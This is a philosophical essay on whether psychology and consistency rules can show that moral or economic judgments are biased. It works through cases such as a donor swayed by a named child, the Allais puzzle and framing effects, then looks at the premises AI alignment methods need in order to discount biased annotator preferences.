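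As with planners, how strongly a set of judgments J supports a view of moral truth M depends on P(d), the prior probability of each distortion d. Yeo's *A Bayesian Analysis of Debunking Arguments in Ethics* also treats debunking as a matter of degrees of confidence. Psychology can show what causes J, for example that a name increases donations or that muscular force lowers approval, but whether such a cause is a distortion depends on M. Psychology alone therefore cannot supply P(d), just as measuring how impatient the smoker is could not show whether her impatience is a flaw.

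The analogy is weaker where starting beliefs are concerned. The observer in Theorem 1 begins with no view about which decompositions are likely, while a debunker begins with many moral beliefs, some of them very secure. A debunker can therefore dismiss the contrary account, much as the commenter with the sandwich could dismiss reversed preferences. The debunker still needs moral premises, and these beliefs supply them. Because of this difference, the analogy does not support general moral scepticism. Kumar and May quote the philosopher Katia Vavova's remark that if we assume nothing about morality, "we have no idea if evolutionary forces would have pushed us" towards the truth or away from it. Vavova's *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision* examines what could count as evidence of moral error.

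Moral truth may also differ from what a person values. One woman may value smoking and another may not, without either being mistaken. If moral truth is the same for everyone and two people disagree about whether an act is wrong, at least one of them is mistaken. Moral truth may also have to satisfy general constraints, such as not depending on the order in which someone reads about two cases, whereas a reward function can give any score to any action in any situation. These differences help a debunker show that somebody has made a mistake, but not who made it or which judgment is wrong.

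The moral case is harder in another respect. We can imagine the smoker having different values and compare her with people who do have them. But many philosophers think that basic moral truths could not have been otherwise, so it is unclear what it would mean to ask how the donor would judge if they were different. Experimenters also can't set up a task with known moral answers, as they could with the landing pad by choosing its position. Some philosophers, however, think that moral truth for a person is whatever that person would accept after full reflection. On their view, the two problems are largely the same, and the disagreement is about what counts as reflecting well.

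### Whether the donor made a mistake

The donor's case meets Kumar and May's conditions for a narrow argument better than most. We are supposing that he gives more because of the name, so the influence on him is substantial, whether or not it is common in other people. He may have believed that the named child was more seriously ill, or that the fund would spend its money badly. Sending him several appeals that differed only in the name could show him that neither belief made the difference. People often don't know what they are responding to, so psychology can contribute by finding out, and Berker's objection doesn't challenge that contribution.

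Next he has to decide whether the name is irrelevant. Greene's trade would replace the question "Does this child have a stronger claim on me than those eight?" with "Should my gift depend on whether a letter contains a name?" The second question sounds easier, and most people would probably answer no. But Kumar and May warn that a relevant difference can look irrelevant when it is poorly described. The donor might say that he gave because a particular child asked for his help, and that turning away someone who has asked you is worse than failing to support a fund. A psychologist could test whether being asked matters to him apart from the name, but if it does, he still has to judge whether it should.

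If he decides neither the name nor the request matters, he knows his two gifts are inconsistent, but he doesn't know which to change. He gave $20 for one child and $1.25 for each of the eight. To give equally per child, he could raise the second gift to $160 or lower the first to $1.25. He could also give $15 to each appeal, if he thinks fairness applies to requests rather than children. Like the hungry judges, he may have been too harsh in one case or too generous in the other, and he can't choose a correction without a view about how much he owes sick children he will never meet.

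## Whether consistency is a sufficient test of error

The donor can find out that his two gifts conflict without anyone telling him what he owes to sick children. He only has to accept that cases with no important differences should be treated the same. If a formal consistency rule like this were enough to identify errors, an observer would need only the evidence plus a premise that almost nobody rejects. If it isn't enough, the observer must also assume verdicts on particular judgments, such as that a name makes no difference to what a child is owed. People who disagree about those verdicts will then disagree about which judgments are biased.

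### The case for a thin rule

David Hume held that it is not irrational to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on one's finger. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), the philosopher John Broome distinguishes extreme Humeans from moderate ones. Extreme Humeans hold that no preference or combination of preferences is irrational. Moderate Humeans agree that no single preference is irrational but hold that some combinations are. For instance, they consider it irrational to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which violates a requirement called transitivity.

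Moderate Humeanism is neutral between ways of life. A miser, a philanthropist and a contented smoker can all satisfy it. Whitman and Rizzo complained that economists who find a conflict within a person tend to favour whichever side society approves of, whereas a rule that only forbids conflicts favours neither.

Such rules can also expose mistakes that people are glad to correct. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked 150 students to make two choices together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and the second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most students (73%) chose the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they rejected give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance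 of losing $750, so each outcome is $10 better. Only 3% of the students chose that pair, but all of a separate group of 86 people chose it when they were shown the combined odds and amounts.

We need only assume that more money is better than less to call the popular pair a mistake, and the students presumably shared that assumption. But the assumption doesn't show that either choice in the pair is a mistake on its own. A student could correct the mistake by keeping the sure gain and accepting the sure loss, for a certain net loss of $510, or by gambling on both. Neither alternative is worse than the popular pair in every case.

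### One answer too many

Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example is a disease expected to kill 600 people. They told 152 students that one programme would save 200 people, and that another had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. They told 155 other students that 400 people would die under one programme, and that under another there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Saving 200 of 600 people means 400 die, so the two groups had the same options. In the first group, 72% chose the certain outcome, compared with 22% in the second.

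Their explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and that each additional life saved or lost counts a little less than the one before. The word "saved" sets the starting point at 600 deaths, while "die" sets it at no deaths. Suppose the value of a gain or loss is the square root of the number of lives. Then saving 200 people for certain is worth 14.1, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth 8.2, so certainty looks better. Losing 400 people for certain counts as a loss of 20, and a two-thirds chance of losing 600 counts as a loss of 16.3, so the gamble looks better.

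If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the students would have answered the two versions differently (72 − 22 = 50). If they had a definite preference and the wording was irrelevant, they could not have been right both times. But we can't tell from the numbers which answer was wrong. The expected number of deaths is 400 under every programme. Someone who thinks a certain rescue is worth more than a possible one should take the sure option in both versions, and someone who can't accept the certain death of 400 people should gamble in both. Someone who cares only about the expected number can choose either option in each version without error. Goldin and Reck would look to people whose answers don't depend on the wording, but at most 22% of the students would take the sure option both times and at most 28% would gamble both times.

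The conflict also persists after people notice it. Kahneman and Tversky's *Choices, Values, and Frames* (1984) reports that people who reread both versions still wanted the sure option when outcomes were described as lives saved and the gamble when they were described as deaths, and they still wanted their answers to be consistent. Any two of these wishes can be satisfied together, so people can resolve the conflict by giving up any one of the three. The donor has the same three options.

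| What to give up | Disease problem | Donor |
|---|---|---|
| One judgment | Gamble in both versions | Give the named child less |
| The other judgment | Take the sure option in both versions | Give the eight more |
| The rule that links them | Let the wording count | Let the name count |

One formal way of choosing among them is to give up whatever one is least sure of. Suppose the donor starts out 90% sure that names are irrelevant, 80% sure that $20 was right for the named child, and 70% sure that $10 was right for the eight, and treats these as independent. The chance that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50. Once he sees that they can't all be true, he has to divide the chance that each is false by the remaining 0.50. His confidence falls to about 80%, 60% and 40%, and he should probably send the eight more. If he had been 70% sure that names are irrelevant and 90% sure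 about the $10, he should probably have let the name count. The arithmetic is the same for everyone, but the answer comes from the starting confidences, which are verdicts on particular judgments. (A program that cleans its training data by deleting contradictory answers has to get such weights from somewhere too.)

Kahneman and Tversky considered avoiding the conflict by translating every problem into a standard description before deciding, but found this easier to recommend than to do. For a public health programme, the standard description could be the number of deaths from the disease in question, from all diseases, or from all causes. A programme that prevents a third of the deaths from one disease may hardly affect total deaths, so somebody has to decide which of these numbers people ought to use.

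### What makes two options the same

Broome's objection to moderate Humeanism goes deeper, since it questions whether a consistency rule can detect even that *something* is wrong. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, reconstructs the argument, which Broome made with the example of a man called Maurice. Offered a choice between staying home and visiting Rome, Maurice stays home. Offered Rome or mountaineering, he goes to Rome. Offered mountaineering or staying home, he goes mountaineering. His preferences seem to go round in a circle:

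home > Rome > mountaineering > home

Maurice replies that he has not contradicted himself. Staying home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward, and staying home when he could have gone to Rome would not. These are two different options, and with four options the circle disappears:

home (Rome on offer) > Rome > mountaineering > home (mountaineering on offer)

This is a reasonable thing to care about, and many people would accept the explanation, but anyone could explain any circular preference in a similar way. As Broome pointed out, if every difference between two situations is allowed to make the options different, no pattern of choices violates transitivity.

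The greedy decomposition in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof is the limiting case. Its reward function rates whatever the smoker does as best in that situation, so her breakfast resolution and her evening cigarette never concern the same option. Under this decomposition, everyone's behavior is perfectly consistent, including hers. A consistency rule can therefore rule out decompositions only after someone has restricted which differences between situations the reward may depend on.

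Broome offered two ways to ensure that transitivity rules out some patterns of preference. One is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The other is to let people distinguish outcomes as finely as they like, but to require them to be indifferent between outcomes when the difference gives no reason for a preference. Both rely on judgments about which particular preferences are rational, which a moderate Humean is committed to avoiding. Broome concluded that the moderate Humean must become an extreme one or stop being a Humean.

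James Dreier tried to defend the moderate position by asking Maurice what he cares about instead of judging him. If Maurice cares how staying home compares with the particular alternative he is turning down, his choices are rational. If he hadn't noticed that his choices form a circle, or noticed and didn't care about the difference, they are irrational. Dreier proposed checking this by seeing whether Maurice prefers staying home with Rome on offer to going mountaineering. Mamou objects that this check can count sensible people as irrational. Mauricette makes the same three choices because she loves skiing, loves Rome even more, and gets homesick in Italy whenever she knows she could have stayed home. Nothing in her story suggests that she would rather stay home than ski, but her choices make sense.

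Mamou's own defence is that decision theory has always assumed a description of the options that includes everything the chooser cares about. Given such a description, transitivity has content, although the theory can't determine whether the description is a good one. This seems right for people examining their own choices, who can often tell what they care about. It is less help to an observer trying to infer what someone cares about, because the observer would already need to know that to tell whether the person had been inconsistent.

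The difficulty is small in the disease problem. Under Kahneman and Tversky's version of the rule, people who recognise two descriptions as equivalent when they see them side by side should have the same preferences when they see them separately. Hardly anyone who sees "200 saved" beside "400 die" will insist that the wording makes a moral difference. A reader might take "200 people will be saved" to mean *at least* 200, but a clearer sentence would remove that factual misunderstanding.

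Seeing the donor's letters side by side may not help, because he may believe that a named child who asks for his help has a special claim on him. If so, his two gifts are no more inconsistent than giving a nephew a bigger birthday present than a neighbour's son. Broome's restrictions would rule out this defence only if a name gives no reason for a preference, which is what the donor and his critics disagree about. Dreier's question at least lets the donor decide. His gifts are inconsistent by his own standards if the name swayed him without his noticing and he doesn't want it to, but not if he stands by its influence.

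### Asking people which choices were mistakes

Letting people judge whether their own choices are errors is attractive because it doesn't rely on anyone else's values. The test then depends on what people endorse on reflection, which researchers have studied mainly with gambles.

In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais posed a puzzle of this sort to Leonard Savage, an American statistician who was developing the axioms of rational choice. In a standard version, each option's prize depends on which of 100 numbered tickets is drawn.

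| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice 1, safe | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Choice 1, risky | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Choice 2, safe | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| Choice 2, risky | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people, including Savage at first, take the safe option in Choice 1 and the risky one in Choice 2. This breaks his own *sure-thing principle*, which says that tickets paying the same under both options should not affect the choice between them. Without the last column, the two choices are identical. Savage thought it over, switched to the safe option in Choice 2, and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

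Savage could have satisfied the principle just as well by switching to the risky option in Choice 1. He could also have kept both answers and said, with some plausibility, that ending up with nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than ending up with nothing after a long shot. On that view, the two "Nothing" entries in the table are different outcomes, and his first answers were consistent. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2021) defend Savage's reasoning as a way for people to correct their own preferences, but deny that it supports the idea that behavioural scientists can identify errors in other people's.

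In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would follow Savage. They gave 29 people a version of the puzzle with imaginary money, showed each of them an argument for the pattern they had not chosen, and let them choose again. Breaking the principle remained the most common response. In a later repetition with 147 students and real money, 60 students broke the principle at first, and 32 of them switched to respecting it after reading Savage's argument. But of the 87 who had respected it, 33 switched to breaking it after reading Allais's. If a choice is a mistake whenever the person abandons it on reflection, then 32 students were mistaken to break the principle and 33 were mistaken to respect it.

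Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people about the rules before showing them any conflict. They offered 110 students, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, six rules of rational choice, including transitivity and *independence*, which is close to Savage's principle. The rules appeared as diagrams of coloured circles standing for unspecified lotteries. For each rule, students could have their choices made according to it or choose for themselves. Under transitivity, for example, a student who picked A over B and B over C would automatically get A over C. To check that students weren't just agreeing with whatever the experimenters showed them, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, such as one that would give that student C over A.

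Students accepted the rules about 85% of the time and their opposites about 10% of the time. They then made 33 choices between lotteries, which the researchers had picked because people tend to break the rules on them. Students who had accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time and those who had declined it 24% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Finally, the students saw each rule they had accepted next to the choices that broke it, and could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither. Any stage could determine what they were paid.

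Nielsen and Rehbeck later ran a shorter version online with 500 people, using only independence and its opposite. The table gives the percentage of conflicts that ended in each way. In the few remaining conflicts, people did something else, such as changing their choices to a new pair that still broke the rule.

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed the choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
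|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six standard rules, laboratory | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Their opposites, laboratory | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

The laboratory results are good evidence that people hold some formal rules as standards for their own choices, and that many violations are mistakes in Nielsen and Rehbeck's sense, choices the person would not have made knowingly. They support moderate Humeanism to that extent. But the results vary widely between rules. When choices broke the rule that adding a third option should not change the preference between two others, students revised them to follow the rule in 78% of cases. The most popular rule, accepted by 90%, says to prefer a lottery that gives better chances of every prize, and students revised their choices to follow it in only 29%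 of cases.

The online results are harder to reconcile with the idea that people were recognising their errors. Fewer people accepted the opposite of independence than accepted independence, but those who accepted the opposite were just as willing to change their choices to fit it. Some participants may have used whichever rule they were shown to settle choices they found difficult. One participant switched all their inconsistent choices to match the rule, and wrote afterwards that these were "the ones that troubled me most to choose". People who did worse on a test of careful reasoning were also more likely to change their choices than to drop independence (36% against 17%), while those who did better were about equally likely to do either. So it isn't obvious that more reflection would lead more people to accept independence.

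Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, in *Reconsidering mistakes* (2026), reanalysed the data and repeated the experiment with 451 people, concentrating on the rule about third options. They confirmed that people want to follow the standard rules, but found evidence that people see their violations as mistakes only when they break the third-option rule or transitivity. They suggest that the other rules may be too complicated for people to notice when they break them. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) raises another possibility, that people keep their violations on purpose because they think the violations are rational. Both explanations fit a person who leaves a conflict alone, so that behaviour doesn't show which is right.

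Presentation and order also matter. A rule may be more appealing as a diagram of coloured circles than as an argument about a particular million dollars. Among Nielsen and Rehbeck's students, 31% left the conflict unresolved the first time a given rule was at issue and 40% did so the last time, a difference that may be due to chance. In another version of the experiment, where students paid $1 to choose for themselves, the share rose from 33% to 65%, which is unlikely to be chance. Nielsen and Rehbeck attribute this to fatigue. If they are right, whether a particular choice counts as a mistake depends partly on whether the student was tired at the time.

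Even an alert person may be a poor judge of their own errors. In 2015, Scopelliti and others developed a scale to measure the *bias blind spot*, people's tendency to see bias in others more readily than in themselves. People with a larger blind spot paid less attention to advice and gained less from training meant to reduce another bias, and the blind spot was distinct from low intelligence. So the donor's sincere statement that the name didn't influence him, or that it did and he approves, is weaker evidence than it seems. But someone who dismisses his approval as a blind spot needs independent grounds for thinking he is biased, including a judgment about whether a name should influence him.

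### What would favour each side

A thin rule would have more support if people with very different values resolved conflicts in their choices the same way, whatever order they saw things in. Nielsen and Rehbeck's 78% figure doesn't establish this, because students could satisfy the rule by changing either choice. Two students who accepted the same rule and started with the same conflict could have ended up with opposite preferences, each believing they had corrected a mistake.

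Suppose researchers sent several hundred donors both kinds of letter, varying which came first, then let them compare their gifts and asked whether the name should count. If nearly everyone said it shouldn't and settled on similar amounts per child, an observer could correct for names without taking a position on what anybody owes. If donors who believe in special obligations kept the difference and donors who count every child equally removed it, what counted as an error would depend on the donors' views about names, and the rule would only have revealed their disagreement. If the answers depended on which letter came first, an observer could not use them to determine which gift was the mistake.

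Even the most favourable result would depend on the premise that what donors say after comparing the letters should overrule what they did before. This is a modest premise, and for many purposes a good one, since most people would rather be held to the gift they chose with both letters in front of them. It is easier to defend as a guide to what donors value than to what they owe the eight children, because donors who all agree after careful thought can still be wrong about what they owe.

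## What AI methods for discounting biased judgments assume

Developers train language models partly on human comparisons, in which an annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the one they think is better. The developers then train a second program, the reward model, to score the picked answers higher, and adjust the language model until it writes answers that score well. Annotators' random mistakes mostly cancel out over many comparisons, but if most annotators make the same mistake, the reward model learns it as a preference and the language model repeats it in its answers to users.

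Researchers have proposed several ways to discount biased judgments, and each needs some way of recognising them. Few papers in the field say much about how to do this. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on fitting AI systems to human values and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in.

### Giving suspect comparisons less weight

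Horter and colleagues keep every comparison but let some count for less. They replace the fixed β of the Boltzmann formula with a separate value for each comparison:

β = logistic(k · (θ − D)), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

D is the estimated probability that a cognitive bias influenced the choice. θ is the value of D at which β equals one half, and k sets how sharply β falls around that point. A language model estimates D from the prompt, the two answers and the annotator's choice.

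Suppose the donor works as an annotator. A user has asked how to split a gift between one named sick child and a fund for eight unnamed ones, and the donor prefers the answer that gives the named child more. Let k be 10 and θ be 0.5. If the judging model puts the chance that the name biased him at 80%, β is logistic(−3), or about 0.05. If it puts the chance at 20%, β is logistic(3), or about 0.95. His choice therefore has about twenty times as much influence in one case as in the other, although he did exactly the same thing. (On their larger dataset, Horter and colleagues used a k of 30 and a θ of 0.4. With those settings, a D of 0.8 gives a β of about six in a million, which amounts to deleting the comparison.)

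Suppose that three annotators out of four agree with the donor and one prefers the answer that gives every child the same amount. If β is 1 for everybody, the best-fitting reward model scores the donor's answer ln 3, or about 1.1, above the other. If β is 0.05 for the three and 0.95 for the one, the equal-shares answer scores about 2.5 higher, so one annotator's judgment outweighs the other three. But if all four had agreed with the donor, no positive β could have changed which answer scored higher, because lowering β weakens a comparison without reversing it, so the method needs some annotators who avoided the supposed bias.

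Horter and colleagues tested the method on simulated annotators with two collections of questions. The smaller has 205 multiple-choice questions with correct answers, covering eight biases, including the gambler's fallacy and the sunk cost fallacy. The larger has about 30,000 test cases covering 30 biases, with a numerical measure of how biased each option is. For the smaller collection, a language model picked the answer that best matched the bias, to serve as the mistake. For the larger one, they counted the least biased option as correct and the most biased as the mistake. They then built training data in which the mistake was preferred in three of every four comparisons.

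The answer keys determine which responses count as errors here. One question describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination as a student, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the feminist bank teller. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so that option cannot be more likely, and few people would object to an answer key that marks that choice wrong.

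Judged by these keys, the method worked well. On the larger collection, a language model answered correctly 42.4% of the time before this training and 67.6% after it. Training on the same data with a fixed β lowered this to about 2%. On the smaller collection, the new method reached 49.2% and a fixed β about 10%, although the test had only 21 questions. The model's score on an unrelated test of truthfulness hardly changed. Treating all comparisons alike, as a fixed β does, is not a neutral choice either, since it taught the model the majority's mistakes almost perfectly.

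For certain biases, the judging model tended to point to the wrong answer, so Horter and colleagues checked it against the answer keys for 20 examples of each bias and reversed its scores where it had them backwards. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that observation alone cannot rule out a person whose values and planner both have reversed signs. Here, fewer than 600 labelled examples were enough to remove the same kind of ambiguity, because somebody had already decided which answers were mistakes.

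The gains depended on how accurate the judge was. For the 21 kinds of bias on which it was right more than 85% of the time, the trained model beat the fixed-β model by over 80 percentage points. For the four on which it was right less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. Horter and colleagues also added random noise to the judge's scores until its accuracy fell from 83% to 57%, and by their measure the reweighting still did more good than harm. This suggests that the method can tolerate random errors, but it is weaker evidence that the method can tolerate a judge that regularly mistakes a particular value for a bias. Those errors all push in the same direction, and an answer key written by people who share the judge's view would not reveal them.

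In another experiment relevant to trusting choices made under good conditions, Horter and colleagues scored only the situation, meaning how likely a question was to provoke a bias, and ignored which answer the annotator chose. Accuracy on the smaller collection was 9.4%, no better than with a fixed β, whereas scoring the chosen answer gave 54.6%. This is because scoring only the situation gives every comparison on a question the same weight, so three mistaken choices still outweigh one correct choice. An analyst can apply Bernheim and Rangel's proposal to delete choices made in suspect situations without deciding which option is right. Scoring the answer gives up that advantage, since the judge must decide which answer is mistaken.

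Horter and colleagues left out the questions about stereotyping because they considered it a social bias, not a cognitive one. That distinction is hard to draw, because a common explanation of the Linda mistake is that she fits people's picture of a feminist better than their picture of a bank teller. Leaving these questions out was probably sensible, since it limited the test to questions with less disputed answers. But that limit also means the results provide little evidence about how the method would handle moral judgments.

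They also admit that letting a language model override people's stated preferences risks paternalism. They respond that they do this only where decades of psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. That is a good defence for the Linda question, but in the donor's case the experiments could show only that a name changes what he gives, not that it shouldn't.

### Dropping inconsistent annotators

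Some ratings look unreliable even without an answer key, because the same person rated the same thing differently at other times. One annotator rated an exchange in which a user says hello and a chatbot says hello back and offers to help. The annotator rated it three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, collected cases like this from two public datasets and argue that many annotations do not express preferences at all.

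In one dataset, they found 44 cases in which someone gave the same exchange ratings that differed by 15 to 90 points. They classed 25 as "non-attitudes", ratings from people with no real opinion, which developers should exclude or give less weight. They classed 14 as "constructed preferences", which people form on the spot from whatever seems important at the time, and which may still carry some information. They attributed four to confusion or inattention and one to a real but unsettled opinion.

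Ghafouri and colleagues did much of the sorting by asking whether they could think of a reasonable preference that would lead someone to rate the exchange higher or lower. The annotators' scores would not have been enough to separate the two categories, because the average swing was similar, at 36.5 points for non-attitudes and 33.1 for constructed preferences. When someone gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral answer about Kanye West as a role model, the change counted as a constructed preference, since the answer might seem balanced or evasive. When someone gave 89 and later 15 to a correct explanation of the rules of geocaching, the change counted as a non-attitude.

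This premise is easy to accept for a greeting, since it is hard to see what anybody could be expressing by rating "hello" at both 10 and 100. The geocaching case is less clear, because a reader may want more detail on one day than on another. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently, and that a non-attitude and a very unstable preference can look identical. If the donor rated the same advice higher when the child in it had a name, the result would depend on whether the researcher could think of a reason to care about names. A researcher who saw no reason could discard the donor's ratings, while one who did would keep them and treat them with caution.

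The other dataset asks people how harmful it would be to answer various requests. Ghafouri and colleagues measured each annotator's steadiness by comparing how much their ratings varied among requests on the same theme with how much they varied among randomly chosen requests they had rated. The steadier half of the annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the less steady half. Leaving out the less steady half would raise the overall average by only about half that gap, though the paper describes the whole gap as the shift that filtering produces. In small groups like those developers often use, removing the less steady annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests.

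These figures assume that requests on the same theme deserve similar ratings. Suppose a strict annotator rates five requests about self-harm at 90, 95, 100, 95 and 90. A more selective annotator gives 10 to three requests from people who want to know the risks so they can avoid them, and 90 to two requests for instructions. If random selections of either annotator's ratings have a variance of 1,000, the strict annotator has an inconsistency ratio below 0.02 and the selective one has a ratio above 1.5. By this measure, the selective annotator is unreliable. Yet in the same paper, Ghafouri and colleagues expect a sensible annotator to rate a request about self-harm lower when it mentions wanting to avoid the risks. The measure may therefore partly explain why consistent annotators looked stricter, since annotators can be consistent by disapproving of everything on a theme.

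Their test of wording has a similar premise. One researcher decided which pairs of requests were equivalent and, for the other pairs, which request was worse. The researcher counted two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems as equivalent, but 24% of annotators rated them more than 30 points apart. Annotators also rated one version 15 points more harmful on average, so either the wording swayed many people in the same direction or they saw a difference that the researcher did not.

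A filter for inconsistency also misses consistent errors. If the donor favours named children every time, the filter keeps his judgments, but it discounts them if he starts to doubt himself and answers differently from week to week.

### Correcting judgments towards an ideal

Some philosophers have proposed using AI to work out what a person would judge if their thinking were free of certain faults. In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) suggest that AI could improve moral judgments by helping people avoid ignorance, confusion and bias. Their main example is deciding which patients should receive donated kidneys.

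Correcting ignorance is the easiest to defend. If someone ranks one patient above another without knowing that the kidney would probably fail in the first patient's body, they would want to be told. Correcting confusion, such as misreading a table of waiting times, is similar. Correcting bias is harder to defend. Almost everyone agrees that an official shouldn't favour a cousin, but people disagree about whether ranking a patient of 30 above one of 60 is biased. Some think the younger patient has a stronger claim because they have had less life so far, and others think this is prejudice against the old. A program that hides patients' ages treats age as a source of bias, while one that shows them allows that age may be a reason.

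Later tests can confirm a cancer diagnosis, but no test can show who deserved a kidney. A program can learn what people think about age, and even what they think when calm and well informed, but its designer has to decide whether those judgments need correcting.

Giubilini and Savulescu, in *The artificial moral advisor*, describe an adviser that would be disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but start from the user's own principles and values. This avoids imposing the designer's views on how much each child matters. If the donor tells the adviser that every child's health counts equally, it can point out that his two gifts don't fit that principle. But it then has to treat the principle as his real view and the gifts as lapses, though he could equally revise the principle. The requirement to be dispassionate favours the principle over his feeling for the named child.

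In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) made the much more ambitious proposal that a very powerful AI should aim for roughly what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up farther together. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* explains the idea with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this should give him box B, because he would have asked for it if he had known.

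In the box example, Fred's goal stays fixed while his information improves, so the only assumption needed is that he wants the diamond more than he wants box A. More information would not settle the smoker's case, because she already knows the risks. Appealing to the person she wishes she were might settle it, but she wishes to be a non-smoker at breakfast and may not after dinner. Yudkowsky also requires the extrapolation to proceed as we wish it to. The choice of method then depends on the same wishes the method was meant to improve, and people disagree about whether, for example, studying statistics or living in a monastery makes someone wiser.

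Learning more can change what people want as well as how they try to get it. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer, who wants to hunt well and become chief, with a modern computer scientist absorbed in a question about a mathematical game. If enough extra knowledge would turn the hunter-gatherer into someone like the computer scientist, it is unclear whether acting on the computer scientist's wishes would help the hunter-gatherer.

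Yudkowsky's proposal would avoid some disputed premises because the AI would act on extrapolated wishes only where they converge. If well-informed donors still disagreed about whether names matter, the AI would have no instruction about names and would not have to call either group biased. But the AI might have very little to do, and somebody would still have to decide how much agreement counts as convergence.

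Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, compares current training methods to the search for reflective equilibrium. In this analogy, raw text from the internet corresponds to unfiltered moral reactions, and annotators' comparisons correspond to considered judgments. Written principles, such as the "constitutions" that some companies train models on, can be revised in light of those judgments. Brophy objects that in practice developers choose the principles and then hold them fixed. He proposes a score that measures how badly a model's judgments conflict with its principles and with background theories. A lasting conflict would prompt people to review the principles as well as the model.

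This would make training easier to correct, because designers could revise or drop a principle that produces bad verdicts. But the background theories Brophy would use to vet judgments include research on cognitive bias and Joshua Greene's theory of moral judgment. Greene's theory supports discounting the refusal to push a man off a footbridge only when combined with a disputed moral premise. If designers treat the theory as settled psychology, they will adopt his side of a moral dispute as if it were a scientific finding. Brophy accepts that the process can end in several coherent sets of views, and suggests comparing them by how much they explain or training different models on different constitutions. Neither method would identify which judgments were errors.

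### Working with the premise in view

All of these procedures need a premise, and the simplest step developers can take is to publish it. Horter and colleagues describe their datasets, their settings and the bias they excluded, and Ghafouri and colleagues print the criteria they used to judge one request worse than another. Publishing a premise doesn't make it right, and people who use a chatbot seldom read a paper's appendix, but a reader who disagrees can see exactly where and object.

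Developers can also test how much a result depends on assumptions about which choices are suspect. The table shows the earlier case of four annotators, three of whom favour the named child, under different assumptions.

| What the judging model assumes | β for the three who favour the named child | β for the one who favours equal shares | Learned result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names distract people | 0.05 | 0.95 | Equal shares ahead by 2.5 |
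| Neither choice is biased | 0.95 | 0.95 | Named child ahead by 1.2 |
| People choose equal shares to avoid thinking | 0.95 | 0.05 | Named child ahead by 4.9 |

Because the rows disagree, the developers still need to argue about names, and they know that this lesson came from their premise and not from their annotators. Researchers often run a weaker check in which they vary a numerical threshold. Ghafouri and colleagues report that their classifications hold up if the threshold for an inconsistent rating is 10 or 20 points instead of 15. This shows that the threshold matters little, but it doesn't test whether the paired requests were equivalent.

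#### Guarding against the worst case

Another approach is to keep several decompositions and choose the option with the best worst-case result across them. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out how to do this when the evidence leaves many reward functions possible. They consider the whole set, whereas most existing methods pick one reward function more or less arbitrarily and act as if it were true. The safest estimate of how much a person prefers one course of action to another is halfway between the lowest and highest figures that the reward functions in the set give, and the worst possible error is half the distance between those figures.

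In their example, a simulated person called Alice likes some objects on a road more than others, and the program has to estimate how much she prefers one way of driving to another. The true value is 0.39. Six pieces of evidence about her are consistent with any value from −0.62 to 1.02, so the program answers 0.20, the midpoint, and reports that it could be wrong by up to 0.82. Arbitrarily picking a reward function that fits the evidence could have produced an error of up to 1.64.

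Suppose an assistant has to divide $90 of the donor's money between the named child and the eight. If his gifts express his values, he wants the child to have twice as much as the fund, so the child should get $60. If the name misled him and he cares about every child equally, each of the nine should get $10. The safest amount for the named child is $35, because it is at most $25 away from what he wants under either account. But $35 is not the right amount under either one, and Lazzati and Metelli point out that the safest choice need not match any of the candidates.

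This approach replaces a premise about which account is true with one about which accounts to include. If the assistant also allows that the donor may want the whole $90 to go to the fund, the range becomes $0 to $60 and the safest amount drops to $30. If it allows every account that fits his behaviour, including the one on which he wants sick children to stay sick, the range is no longer useful. Lazzati and Metelli tabulate the reward functions that remain possible given each kind of evidence, and every entry depends on an assumed link between reward and behaviour. For example, the person may plan perfectly, fall short of perfect planning by no more than a given amount, or choose by the Boltzmann formula. Setting the allowed shortfall requires deciding how much error to expect from people.

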